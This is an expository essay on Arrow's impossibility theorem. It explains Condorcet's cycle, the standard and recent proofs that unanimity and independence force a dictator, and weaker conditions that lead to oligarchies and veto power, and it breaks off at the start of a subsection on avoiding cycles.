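# Arrow's Theorem, Dictatorship and the Concentration of Voter Influence

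## Rankings, unanimity and what counts as a dictator

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. The members may be citizens electing a president or a committee ranking job applicants. In both cases, each person ranks some alternatives from better to worse, and a rule combines the rankings. The field's best-known result is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that produce a ranking of at least three alternatives for the whole group. If such a rule meets a few conditions that look mild individually, the group follows the preferences of one particular voter no matter how everybody else votes. Economists call that voter a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, has a similar conclusion for rules that pick a single winner and never reward a voter for lying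 about their preferences.

One of Arrow's mild-looking conditions is unanimity, which requires the group to rank a above b if everyone prefers a to b. Many rules satisfy unanimity and still share power widely, such as majority voting between two alternatives, so unanimity alone does not force a dictatorship. It does so only in combination with other conditions, and much of the research on the subject tries to work out which conditions these are and what happens when they hold only approximately.

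### Profiles and rules

Suppose three voters each rank three alternatives, a, b and c, from best to worst, possibly with ties. Each ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives the voter either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so a voter who ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, must rank a at least as high as c.

A profile is a list giving every voter's ranking of the alternatives. Here is one:

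- Voter 1: a above b above c
- Voter 2: c above a above b
- Voter 3: b above c above a

If voter 1 swaps b and c, the profile changes. There are six ways to rank three alternatives without ties, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. If ties are allowed, there are 13 rankings and 13³ = 2,197 profiles, a count that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

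A social welfare function is a rule that turns each profile into one ranking for the group. The name comes from welfare economics, where the alternatives are states of society, such as ways of distributing goods. One such rule orders the alternatives by how many voters put them first. Another copies voter 1's ranking. A social choice function turns each profile into only one winning alternative, such as the one with the most first places, with ties broken alphabetically. If the winner becomes unavailable, a group with a full ranking can move to the next alternative, whereas a group with only a winner has to start again. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, wanted a ranking because a community makes choices repeatedly and not every alternative will be available each time.

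Both kinds of rule are mathematical functions, so the same profile always yields the same result. A rule that draws one ballot at random and follows it is therefore neither a social welfare function nor a social choice function.

### What a rule might have to satisfy

Unrestricted domain means that the rule returns an answer for every possible profile. Arrow wanted this because people usually have to settle on a rule before they know what the voters will want. The requirement is not always sensible. If the alternatives are ways of dividing a pie, and everyone involved is known to be selfish, the rule does not need to handle voters who prefer a smaller slice.

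Unanimity, which economists also call the Pareto condition, means that if every voter ranks a above b, the group ranks a above b. This condition is weak because a single dissenting voter makes it inapplicable to a pair, even in an electorate of a hundred. In the profile above, voters disagree on every pair of alternatives, so unanimity does not constrain the group's ranking. Some familiar rules still violate it. If all three voters rank a above b above c, and the group ranks alternatives by their number of first places, b and c tie at zero, although every voter prefers b to c.

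Independence (in full, the independence of irrelevant alternatives) means that the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b. It is a condition on pairs of profiles, which makes it harder to grasp than the others. Compare the profile above with this one:

- Voter 1: b above a above c
- Voter 2: b above c above a
- Voter 3: c above a above b

The position of b has changed in every list, but voter 1 still prefers a to c, and the other two still prefer c to a. Independence therefore requires the group to rank a and c the same way in both profiles. Ranking the alternatives by their number of first places also violates independence. In the original profile each alternative has one first place, so a and c tie. In the new profile c has one and a has none, so c moves ahead. The Borda rule, which awards points for every position in a voter's list, violates independence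 too.

Independence is the most disputed of Arrow's conditions. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and work from what remains of each list, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the example does not quite fit the condition, because independence compares two profiles in which preferences differ, while the death changes only who can take office. The example supports a kind of consistency that is close to independence but arguably distinct from it.

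### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published the three-voter profile above in 1785, in a long essay on the probability of majority decisions. Voting theory took up only a small part of the 495-page book, according to Barnett's *The French Connection*. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) presents the example with the same three rankings. Suppose the group compares the alternatives two at a time and decides each comparison by majority.

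| Comparison | Voter 1 (a, b, c) | Voter 2 (c, a, b) | Voter 3 (b, c, a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | a | b | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | c | b | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

The group puts a above b, b above c, and c above a. This is a cycle, and no ranking can contain one. The group also has no best alternative, because whichever one it picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other one. The cycle arises even though each voter's own ranking is transitive, and each voter is outvoted on exactly one comparison.

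Condorcet called such outcomes "contradictory systems" and thought they could arise only where the voters' opinions were uncertain, according to a translated passage on the website of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). On this view a vote is partly an attempt to find the correct answer, so Condorcet looked for a procedure that would pick the candidate most likely to be right. Modern theorists mostly conclude instead that pairwise majority voting cannot guarantee a ranking, although it satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, always producing a ranking is the only one of Arrow's conditions that pairwise majority voting fails.

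### Arrow's question

Arrow, then still a graduate student, asked whether any voting method could avoid the defect Condorcet had found in one. He read a version of his paper on the question to the Econometric Society in December 1948, published it in 1950, and expanded it into the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. Earlier writers had mostly studied the properties of particular voting procedures, while Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures have them.

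Mossel asks whether a group that still decides pair by pair can escape the paradox by using some function other than majority. It can if it copies voter 1 on every pair, because voter 1's ranking contains no cycle and so the group's contains none either. But this gives voter 1 all the power, and Arrow wanted to know whether there was a better function.

Arrow concluded in his 1950 paper that, with at least three alternatives and voters free to rank them in any order, every social welfare function that satisfies the remaining conditions is "either imposed or dictatorial". A rule is imposed if, for some pair of alternatives x and y, the group can never rank y strictly above x, even if every voter does.

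In 1950 Arrow did not assume unanimity but derived it from three other conditions: independence, the requirement that the rule not be imposed, and the requirement that x not lose its place above y merely because voters come to think better of x. Since the rule is not imposed, the group ranks x above y at some profile. If every voter then moves x to the top of their list and changes nothing else, the group must still rank x above y, by the third condition. By independence, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters compare those two, so the group ranks x above y at every profile where all the voters do, which is unanimity. Arrow restated the conditions in the second edition of the book, in 1963, and the version now standard assumes unanimity from the start.

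### One voter, every profile

A voter is a dictator of a social welfare function if, at every profile and for every pair of alternatives x and y, the group ranks x strictly above y whenever that voter does. A dictator of a social choice function is a voter who, at every profile, likes the winner at least as much as any other alternative that could win at some profile.

A dictator is a single voter with whom the group agrees at every profile. This is a much stronger condition than the group agreeing at every profile with some voter, who may differ from one profile to the next. When three people choose between two alternatives by majority vote, at least two of them always get the result they wanted, so the weaker condition holds at all eight profiles. But each voter loses when the other two vote the opposite way, so nobody is a dictator. The encyclopedia entry on social choice theory describes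 the dictator as an "antecedently fixed individual", meaning someone we could name before seeing any ballots.

The definition requires only that the group's ranking agree with the dictator's strict preferences. It does not mention power, and agreement can come about in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem gives the example of Zelig, a conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. If Zelig is on a committee of three that decides by majority, at least two members will always have the same ranking, and Zelig will always be one of them. Zelig therefore meets the definition of a dictator without leading anyone. The example depends on a restricted domain, because profiles in which nobody shares Zelig's ranking never occur. Under unrestricted domain they do, and a dictator must prevail even when every other voter holds the opposite view,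 so it would be hard to describe the dictator as a follower.

A dictator also differs from a pivotal voter, who can change the outcome at a given profile by changing their own vote. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, adds an intermediate notion, the local dictator, who can settle the group's ranking of every pair at one profile while the other voters keep their votes fixed. Suppose voters 1 and 2 both rank a above b above c, voter 3 ranks c above b above a, and the majority decides each pair. Voters 2 and 3 disagree about every pair, so the group will adopt whatever ranking voter 1 submits, which makes voter 1 a local dictator. Voters 1 and 3 also disagree about every pair, so voter 2 is a local dictator at the same profile. A rule with three alternatives cannot have two dictators, since they would sometimes want opposite things, and this rule has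 none: if voter 3 switches to the ranking the other two hold, no voter can change the outcome alone. Proving that a voter who is decisive at one profile is decisive at all of them requires Arrow's other conditions.

A dictator's ties can leave some decisions to other voters, because the definition covers only strict preferences. Arrow supposed that a dictator who was indifferent between two alternatives would leave the choice to some or all of the others. A serial dictatorship does this in a set order: voter 2 settles voter 1's ties, voter 3 settles any that remain, and so on. If voter 1 puts a first and is indifferent between b and c, while voter 2 ranks c above b above a, the group's ranking is a, then c, then b. Only voter 1 is a dictator in the exact sense. How much voter 2 decides depends on how often voter 1 is indifferent. If voter 1 never is, voter 2 decides nothing. When students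 pick dormitory rooms in order of age, the second-oldest can decide a great deal, since the oldest may not care who sleeps in the other rooms.

An agenda setter has another kind of power. Suppose Condorcet's three voters answer truthfully in each round, and a chair with no vote decides which two alternatives meet first, with the winner then facing the third. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. Starting with b against c makes a the final winner, and starting with c against a makes b the final winner. The chair can therefore get any of the three results. Deliberative bodies commonly work through their options by successive pairwise votes, and Arrow cited proposals before Congress for federal aid to schools as a case of the cycle in practice. The chair is still not a dictator, because the chair's preferences are not part of the profile and the power disappears when one alternative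 beats both of the others. That alternative then wins whatever the order of the votes.

### From unanimity to concentrated power

With three or more alternatives, pairwise majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator, but it sometimes produces cycles. The Borda rule satisfies unanimity and always produces a ranking, also without a dictator, but it violates independence. So a rule that satisfies unanimity is forced to have a dictator only when it must also satisfy independence and guarantee a ranking over a wide enough range of profiles.

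Under Arrow's definition a voter either is a dictator or is not, so the definition does not measure how close a rule comes to dictatorship. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives without ties, and a rule copies voter 1 at 215 of the 216 profiles and voter 2 at the last, where the two disagree. This rule has no dictator, though voters 2 and 3 could fairly object that they have almost no say. Describing such cases requires a measure of how much each voter matters. Condorcet had used probability, but only to study majority voting, while Arrow considered every possible rule without using probability. Mossel describes work since the 1980s that combines the two approaches. Its basic quantity is a voter's influence, which *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) defines as the probability that the voter is pivotal. One can then ask how close a rule must be to dictatorship if it rarely produces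 cycles.

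## Arrow's theorem: how the power to decide shrinks to one voter

In its standard form, Arrow's theorem concerns a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives. If a social welfare function returns a ranking for every profile and satisfies unanimity and independence, one of the voters is a dictator. The usual proof starts with the whole electorate, which decides how any two alternatives are ranked when it is unanimous. It then shows that some smaller set of voters must have the same power, then a smaller set still, until only one voter is left.

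If no ranking contains ties, the converse also holds, because a rule that copies one voter's ranking satisfies both conditions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) therefore presents the theorem as saying that a rule satisfies unanimity and independence if and only if it copies a single voter.

Arrow restated the conditions in 1963 because Julian Blau had pointed out an error in the original theorem six years earlier. According to Cato's *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* (2013), most proofs since then have had the same two stages. "Field expansion" shows that a coalition with power over one pair of alternatives has power over all pairs. "Group contraction" shows that any such coalition with more than one member contains a smaller coalition with the same power.

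### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

A coalition is decisive for a over b if the group ranks a above b whenever all the coalition's members do, however the other voters rank them. Gaertner's textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* also uses a weaker property. A coalition is almost decisive for a over b if the group ranks a above b whenever all the members do and every other voter ranks b above a. An almost decisive coalition may not be decisive, because a perverse rule could rank a above b when all the other voters oppose the coalition, but reverse the result when some of them switch to agreeing with it. Arrow's 1950 conditions excluded such rules directly, but the 1963 version does not, so the proof has to start from the weaker property.

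Suppose that a coalition G is almost decisive for a over b, and let c be any third alternative. The aim is to show that G is decisive for a over c. Take any profile at which all of G's members rank a above c. The other voters may rank a and c in either order, or as equals. Now move b in every voter's list and leave everything else alone. In the lists of G's members, put b between a and c. In all the other lists, put b above both a and c. Then:

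1. G's members rank a above b, and everyone else ranks b above a. Since G is almost decisive for a over b, the group ranks a above b.
2. Every voter ranks b above c, so the group does too, by unanimity.
3. The group therefore ranks a above c, by transitivity.
4. No voter's ranking of a against c has changed, so the group must also have ranked a above c at the original profile, by independence.

This makes G decisive for a over c. A similar argument makes G decisive for c over b. In any profile where G's members all rank c above b, we move a between c and b in the members' lists and below both in everyone else's. Society then ranks c above a by unanimity and a above b because G is decisive for that pair, so it ranks c above b by transitivity. By independence, it also ranks c above b in the original profile.

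So if G is almost decisive over a pair, it is decisive over any pair we get by replacing one of the two alternatives with a third. Repeated replacements reach every pair, including the reverse of the original. For example, we can go from a over b to a over c, then to b over c, then to b over a. Going from a over c back to a over b shows that G is fully decisive over the original pair. The chain is necessary because a single profile cannot cover every pair. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses one profile for all pairs, in which the members rank w above x above y above z, but this fails for the reversed pair because y would have to be both above and below x.

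Independence extends a result about a pair of options from one profile to every profile in which each voter's preference over that pair is unchanged. Unanimity and transitivity extend it from one pair to another. The proof also needs unrestricted domain, which guarantees that the rule produces an outcome for the rearranged lists. *Theory Arrow*, a computer-checked version of the proof that closely follows a 1970 account by the economist Amartya Sen, reports that using independence was the main complication in formalising it.

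Voters cannot divide the decisions among themselves because power over one pair of options spreads to other pairs. Suppose a committee of three lets voter 1 decide between a and b, and settles the other pairs by majority. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence. But if voter 1 ranks a above b above c, and the other two rank b above c above a, the result is a cycle. The group puts a above b because voter 1 does, b above c because everyone does, and c above a because the majority does. To avoid the cycle while voter 1 keeps control over a and b and the group respects the unanimous preference for b over c, voter 1 must also get their way on a against c, where both colleagues disagree.

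### A decisive coalition contains a smaller one

Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive, so at least one decisive coalition exists. Take any decisive coalition with two or more members and divide it into two parts, neither of them empty. Then consider this profile:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part one of the coalition | a | b | c |
| Part two of the coalition | b | c | a |
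| Everyone else | c | a | b |

These are the three rankings from Condorcet's cycle, with sets of voters in place of single voters. If the coalition is the whole electorate, the last row is empty, but the proof still holds. Both parts of the coalition rank b above c, so the group ranks b above c. The rest of the proof depends on how the group ranks a and c.

Suppose the group ranks a above c. Only part one agrees, since part two and everyone else rank c above a. By independence, the group must rank a above c whenever the voters divide this way over a and c. Part one is therefore almost decisive for a over c.

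Suppose instead that the group ranks c at least as high as a. It ranks b above c, so by transitivity it ranks b above a. Only part two ranks b above a, since part one and everyone else rank a above b. By independence, part two is almost decisive for b over a.

Either way, one of the two parts is almost decisive over some pair, and by the spreading argument it is decisive over every pair. If that part has more than one member, we can divide it again. Each division leaves a smaller decisive coalition, so with finitely many voters the process ends at one person who is decisive over every pair, and is therefore a dictator. If we divide the coalition as evenly as possible each time, an electorate of 100 million needs at most 27 divisions. The voting rule determines which part is decisive at each stage. If the rule copies voter 7's ranking, for example, the decisive part is always the one that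 contains voter 7. With infinitely many voters, the divisions might never end, and the theorem fails.

Cato shows that the two stages can also come in the opposite order. For each pair of alternatives, Cato takes a smallest coalition that is almost decisive and proves that it has only one member, then proves that this member is the same for every pair.

When three people vote by majority, any two of them are decisive, so voters 1 and 2 form a decisive coalition, as do voters 2 and 3. Voter 2, the only person in both, is not decisive alone. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* shows that this cannot happen under Arrow's conditions, where the voters common to two decisive coalitions must themselves be decisive. Mathematicians call a family of sets with this property, and a few others, an ultrafilter. The requirement on shared voters means that power cannot depend on numbers alone, even with a very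 high threshold. If any 99 voters out of 100 were decisive, the voters common to all these coalitions would also have to be decisive. But each voter is left out of one of the coalitions, so this decisive group would have no members, which is impossible.

Declaring a tie whenever voters disagree does not get around the theorem, as Arrow's 1950 proof shows for two voters and three alternatives. He first showed that if voter 1 prevails over voter 2 on one pair, voter 1 prevails on all six ordered pairs. So if there is no dictator, the group must be indifferent wherever the two voters have opposite preferences. Now suppose voter 1 ranks a above b above c, and voter 2 ranks c above a above b. Both prefer a to b, so the group must too. They disagree about c against each of the others, so c ties with both a and b. Then a and b must also tie, which contradicts the group's preference for a.

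*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* extends this to any number of voters, showing that under unanimity and independence, the group's ranking has no ties if no voter's ranking does. Suppose the group ties a and b, with some voters preferring a and the rest preferring b. Let the supporters of a rank a above c above b, and let the supporters of b rank c above b above a. Everyone prefers c to b, so the group ranks c above b, and therefore above a. Now suppose instead that the supporters of a rank a above b above c, and the supporters of b rank b above c above a. Everyone prefers b to c, so the group ranks b above c, and therefore a above c. But no voter has changed their ranking of a against c, so the group's reversal violates independence.

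### Two voters who can each change a result

Mossel gives a much shorter proof for rules that use the same function to decide every pair. Each voter answers three yes-or-no questions: is a better than b, is b better than c, and is c better than a? Of the eight possible sets of answers, six correspond to the six rankings without ties, and the other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. The function takes all the voters' answers to one question and returns the group's answer. Independence holds automatically because the group's answer to each question depends only on the voters' answers to that question. The group has a ranking unless its three answers are all the same.

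Suppose that voters 1 and 2 can each change the function's result in some circumstances. Then everyone except voter 1 can answer the first question in a way that leaves the result up to voter 1, and everyone except voter 2 can answer the second question in a way that leaves the result up to voter 2. Suppose they do, and that on the third question voter 1 gives the opposite of their answer to the second question, while everyone else gives the opposite of their answer to the first.

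Every voter has now given at least one yes and one no, so every voter has a genuine ranking, whatever voter 1 says to the first question and voter 2 says to the second. The group's answer to the third question is already settled. Voter 1 can make the group's answer to the first question match it, and voter 2 can do the same for the second. The group's three answers are then the same, so its preferences form a cycle.

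Majority voting among three people provides an example:

| | Is a better than b? | Is b better than c? | Is c better than a? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes (free choice) | no | yes | c, a, b |
| Voter 2 | yes | yes (free choice) | no | a, b, c |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes | b, c, a |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | cycle |

Voters 2 and 3 disagree on the first question, so voter 1 has the casting vote. Voters 1 and 3 disagree on the second, so voter 2 has the casting vote there. The outcome is Condorcet's profile with the first two voters swapped.

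So if a function never produces a cycle, at most one voter can change its result. At least one voter must be able to, because a function with a constant answer gives that answer in all three comparisons, which produces a cycle at every profile. Exactly one voter therefore matters. The group's answer is either always that voter's answer or always the opposite, and unanimity rules out the opposite.

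In this setting, independence and the absence of cycles alone leave one voter in control. Unanimity only ensures that the group follows that voter's preferences instead of reversing them. When a rule may use different functions for different pairs, unanimity also excludes another kind of rule, which Mossel shows avoids cycles. Under such a rule, the group always puts one alternative, say b, last and decides between a and c in any way, including by majority. This can give all the voters a say over a and c, but it violates unanimity because the group would put b last even if every voter put b first.

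The proof requires only that voters 1 and 2 can each change the result for at least one combination of the other voters' answers. Influence is the probability of being pivotal, so a voter who can ever change the result has positive influence. If one function decides every pair and never produces a cycle, one voter has all the influence and the others have exactly zero. Dividing the influence, even very unequally, would produce a cycle for some set of rankings.

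Most proofs of Arrow's theorem assume that the group always has a ranking and deduce that there is a dictator. Condorcet's example starts with majority voting, which has no dictator, and ends in a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, point out that direct proofs in this direction were lacking until recently. Massimo D'Antoni published one in 2025 for rankings without ties, coding each voter's answers as zeros and ones. Livson and Prokopenko add a third symbol for indifference, which extends the proof to rankings with ties.

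Livson and Prokopenko also prove the stronger result that if a rule without a dictator satisfies unanimity and independence, then at some profile the cycle passes through every alternative. If the cycle included only three of ten alternatives, one of the other seven might still beat everything else, and the group could choose it. When the cycle includes all ten, the group has no overall ranking, not even a first or last place.

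### Dictatorship one profile at a time

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) separates the question of what makes a rule dictatorial from the question of why unanimity and independence force it to be so. The two are usually handled together in other proofs. Bonifacio considers only rankings without ties, for both the voters and the group. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the group's ranking matches some voter's and no voter with a different ranking can change the group's ranking by changing their own vote.

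A rule can have many dictatorial profiles without having a dictator. An example is the earlier rule for three voters and three alternatives, which copies voter 1 at 215 of the 216 profiles and voter 2 at the last. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 both disagree with voter 1 at this last profile. The profile is not dictatorial, because voter 1 can change the result by submitting another ranking. Eight other profiles are not dictatorial because voter 2 or voter 3 could change the result by submitting the ranking that produces the exceptional profile. The remaining 207 profiles are dictatorial.

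Bonifacio's answer to the first question is that a rule has a dictator if and only if all its profiles are dictatorial. This does not require unanimity or independence. If there is a dictator, every profile is clearly dictatorial. For the converse, suppose that every profile is dictatorial, and choose one where as few voters as possible hold the ranking P that the group adopts. Suppose that two or more voters hold P. Let all the other voters switch, one at a time, to a different ranking Q. None of them can change the result, so the group still adopts P.

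If one of the voters who hold P switches to a third ranking, R, the new profile is also dictatorial, so the group must adopt P, Q or R. It cannot adopt Q, because the voter who switched does not hold Q and could restore P by switching back. If it adopts P or R, fewer voters hold the group's ranking than at the original profile, which was supposed to have the fewest possible. So only one voter can have held P at the original profile. Everyone else can switch to any ranking without changing the result, so the group adopts P whenever this voter holds it. Bonifacio uses a similar argument to show that the group also adopts any other ranking this voter holds.

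The second question is why unanimity and independence make every profile dictatorial. Suppose some profile is not dictatorial, and the group ranks a above b above c there. Bonifacio first finds a profile where the group has this same ranking but no voter does. If some voters start with this ranking, there is a pair of neighbouring alternatives they can all swap without changing the group's ranking. If there were no such pair, independence and transitivity would make the group's ranking match any ranking these voters chose. No other voter could then change the result, so the original profile would be dictatorial, contradicting the assumption.

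Next, each voter's list is open to a rearrangement that preserves their views on a against b and on b against c:

| Voter's ranking | After rearrangement |
|---|---|
| b, a, c | b, c, a |
| b, c, a | b, c, a |
| a, c, b | c, a, b |
| c, a, b | c, a, b |
| c, b, a | c, b, a |

By independence, the group still ranks a above b and b above c, so by transitivity it still ranks a above c. But all the voters now rank c above a, so the group's ranking violates unanimity. For longer lists, Bonifacio cuts the group's ranking between any two neighbours that a voter ranks the other way, then puts the pieces in reverse order. This always moves the group's last choice above its first.

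The standard proof uses unanimity every time power spreads to another pair, but this proof uses it only at the end. Under independence, if any profile is not dictatorial, then at some profile the group overrules all its members on some pair. The argument that every profile must be dictatorial also works with infinitely many voters, but the step from there to a single dictator works only with finitely many.

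### Rules that only just fail

Arrow noted in his 1950 paper that with majority voting "the paradox need not occur", since it arises only from certain combinations of preferences. But the theorem requires a ranking at every profile, so a single cycle disqualifies a rule, whether the rule produces cycles often or almost never.

Suppose 21 voters compare three alternatives two at a time, and on each pair the group follows voter 1 unless all 20 others disagree. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence. It has no dictator, because the other 20 can overrule voter 1 when they agree. If voter 1 ranks a above b above c, a cycle arises only when all the others prefer c to a but at least one of them agrees with voter 1 on each of the other two pairs. Fewer than one in a million of the possible profiles without ties produce a cycle. For majority voting, the share approaches 8.8 percent as the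 electorate grows, according to Mossel.

Arrow's theorem puts these two rules in the same category, since both satisfy unanimity and independence, have no dictator and sometimes produce a cycle. Yet voter 1 decides almost everything under one rule, while all the voters have equal influence under the other. The classic proofs also leave open whether a rule could share influence equally and still produce a cycle at only one profile in a million, because one bad profile is enough to show that a rule fails, and the proofs do not establish how many others there are.

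## Weaker conditions that still leave power with a few

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a rule that breaks one of its conditions, so economists have dropped or weakened the conditions one at a time to see who then holds power. The rules this allows often have no dictator, but many still give power to a small group or settle most questions before anyone votes.

### Without unanimity

The simplest rules that violate unanimity are not an improvement. One gives the group the same ranking whatever the voters want. The other reverses one voter's ranking, making that voter what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice theory calls an "inverse dictator". Both rules satisfy independence and always produce a ranking.

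In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson showed that replacing unanimity with a much weaker requirement adds few possibilities. The requirement is that no pair of alternatives has a strict order the voters can never change. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) restates his results for rankings that may contain ties. With at least three alternatives and independence, either the group ties all alternatives at every profile, or there is one voter whose strict preferences it always follows or always reverses.

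Wilson also considered independence with no other condition on how the rule responds to voters. There is then a fixed ranking, possibly with ties, whose strict preferences the group never contradicts. To see why, say that x can match y if the group ranks x at least as high as y at some profile. Suppose x can match y at one profile, and y can match z at another. Every voter can have a ranking that orders x and y as in the first profile and y and z as in the second. By independence, the group then ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, so by transitivity x can match z. The alternatives therefore fall into layers whose order never changes, and those in the same layer can all match each other. Within any layer of three or more alternatives, either there is a dictator, possibly an inverse one, or the group always ties all of them.

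*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* lists every rule that satisfies independence and always produces a ranking, when neither the voters nor the group can have ties. Each of these rules divides the alternatives into blocks of one or more and ranks the blocks in an order the voters cannot change. A block of three or more has a dictator, whose ranking of those alternatives the group either copies or reverses. A block of two can use any rule under which both results are possible, including majority voting.

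Suppose three voters rank five alternatives, with a, b and c in the top block and d and e in the bottom block. The group ranks the top block in the reverse of voter 1's order and the bottom block by majority vote.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | e, a, b, d, c |
| Voter 2 | e, d, a, b, c |
| Voter 3 | d, e, a, c, b |
| Group | c, b, a, e, d |

All three voters rank e above a, b and c, but the group puts e fourth. Of the ten pairs, the order of the blocks fixes six, voter 1 settles three (the group reverses voter 1's preferences), and the majority settles one. Using the blocks {a, b}, {c, d} and {e} could avoid giving anyone this much power. Majorities would then decide two pairs, but the order of the blocks would fix the other eight.

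Mossel shows that the argument about two voters who can each change a result also applies to rules for three alternatives that use a different function for each pair. If two of the functions are not constant, the same voter must control both, and the third function cannot depend on anyone else. Otherwise, at least two functions are constant, and one alternative is always ranked first or always ranked last.

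Adding unanimity leaves only one block, because the voters might all prefer an alternative in a lower block to one in a higher block. With at least three alternatives, that block has a dictator, which is Arrow's theorem.

Dividing power among several dictators is possible, but it leaves most pairs fixed. With 100 alternatives in ten blocks of ten, ten people could each dictate over 45 pairs. The order of the blocks would settle the remaining 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs, about 91 percent. Campbell and Kelly (1993), in *t or 1 minus t. That Is the Trade-Off*, proved a general result of this kind for rules that satisfy independence and always produce a ranking, without assuming unanimity. For any fraction t, at least one of the following holds:

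- One person dictates over a set containing at least a fraction t of the alternatives.
- At least a fraction 1 − t of the ordered pairs of alternatives have a group ranking that does not depend on the voters' preferences.

The fraction t is a share of the alternatives, while 1 − t is a share of the pairs. Dictating also has to include dictating in reverse, because a rule with an inverse dictator fixes no pairs.

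For rankings without ties, the trade-off comes from the size of the blocks. If every block contains less than a fraction t of the alternatives, each alternative shares its block with less than a fraction t of the others, so more than a fraction 1 − t of the pairs are fixed. If some block has three or more members and contains at least a fraction t of the alternatives, one voter dictates over it. Campbell and Kelly also show that when voters' rankings have no ties, the ranking of a large fraction of the pairs doesn't depend on the preferences of a large fraction of the voters.

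When voters can have ties, serial dictatorship is only one of the ways to settle the pairs a dictator leaves open. Mossel and Tamuz give the example of a company whose chief executive ranks four options. If the chief executive is indifferent between two of them, another executive might decide, while the remaining employees might vote to settle a tie between the other two. Not every such arrangement works, because the result can be a cycle if the chief executive is indifferent among three options and a different person decides each pair.

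### When ties need not be transitive

Arrow required the group's indifference to be transitive, so if a ties with b and b ties with c, a must tie with c. The philosopher Frederic Schick questioned this. A committee could be evenly divided between a and b, and between b and c, and still have good reason to prefer a to c. We might therefore require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive.

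Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, showed that this leads to what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", a result he first proved in 1969. The liberum veto allowed any one deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a measure. In an oligarchy, a set of voters decides the result when they all agree, and each of them can block a result opposite to their own preference. Gibbard's theorem requires at least three alternatives, finitely many voters, unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence.

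The proof starts like the proof of Arrow's theorem. The argument that power over one pair spreads to every pair uses only strict preferences, so it still works. Now take any two decisive coalitions, G and H, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both G and H | a | b | c |
| Only in G | c | a | b |
| Only in H | b | c | a |
| In neither | c | b | a |

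Suppose everyone in G ranks a above b, everyone in H ranks b above c, and only the voters in both coalitions rank a above c. Because G and H are decisive, the group ranks a above b and b above c, so it must also rank a above c. The voters in both coalitions are therefore decisive over a and c, and so over every pair. There must be at least one such voter, because otherwise the group would rank a above c when everyone prefers c to a. With finitely many voters, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a smallest decisive coalition, M, which lies inside all the others.

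Every member of M has a veto, meaning that the group must rank a at least as high as b whenever any member of M prefers a to b. Suppose instead that member i ranks a above b, but the group ranks b strictly above a. Move a third option c between a and b in i's list, and below both in everyone else's. The group still ranks b above a, by independence, and ranks a above c, by unanimity, so it ranks b above c. Only i ranks c above b, so the other voters form a decisive coalition. But every decisive coalition contains M, and therefore i, which is a contradiction.

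When members of M disagree about a pair, they veto each other's preferences and the group ranks the pair as tied. If no voter is ever indifferent, people outside M have no effect on the result. If the group's indifference must also be transitive, Arrow's theorem applies again. A tie wherever members disagree would then lead to a contradiction, as in Arrow's two-voter proof, so M can have only one member.

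Power can now be equal, because M can be the whole electorate. The group then ranks a above b if everybody does, and otherwise ties them. This is called the Pareto extension rule, but it rarely decides anything. If each voter independently picks a ranking without ties, with all such rankings equally likely, the m members of an oligarchy agree on a given pair with probability 2^(1−m). On average, an oligarchy of two settles half the pairs, one of three settles a quarter, and one of ten settles one in 512. In Condorcet's profile, giving all three voters a veto produces a tie on every pair.

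Letting a group leave alternatives unranked instead of tied does little to spread power. Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026) note in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* that in 1984 John Weymark found oligarchies for group preferences that are transitive but may be incomplete.

Some voters can also have a veto under a weaker independence condition. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) considers rules that limit how the group preference between two alternatives can change when every voter's view of that pair stays the same. A strict preference can become a tie, but it cannot reverse. If there are at least four alternatives and finitely many voters, and the rule satisfies unanimity and gives transitive group preferences, there is still a set of voters who each have a veto. If they all prefer a to b, the group must rank a at least as high as b.

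### When only cycles have to be avoided

A group can choose a best alternative from any finite list as long as its strict preferences contain no cycle of any length. This condition allows the group to rank a above b and b above c but tie a with c.

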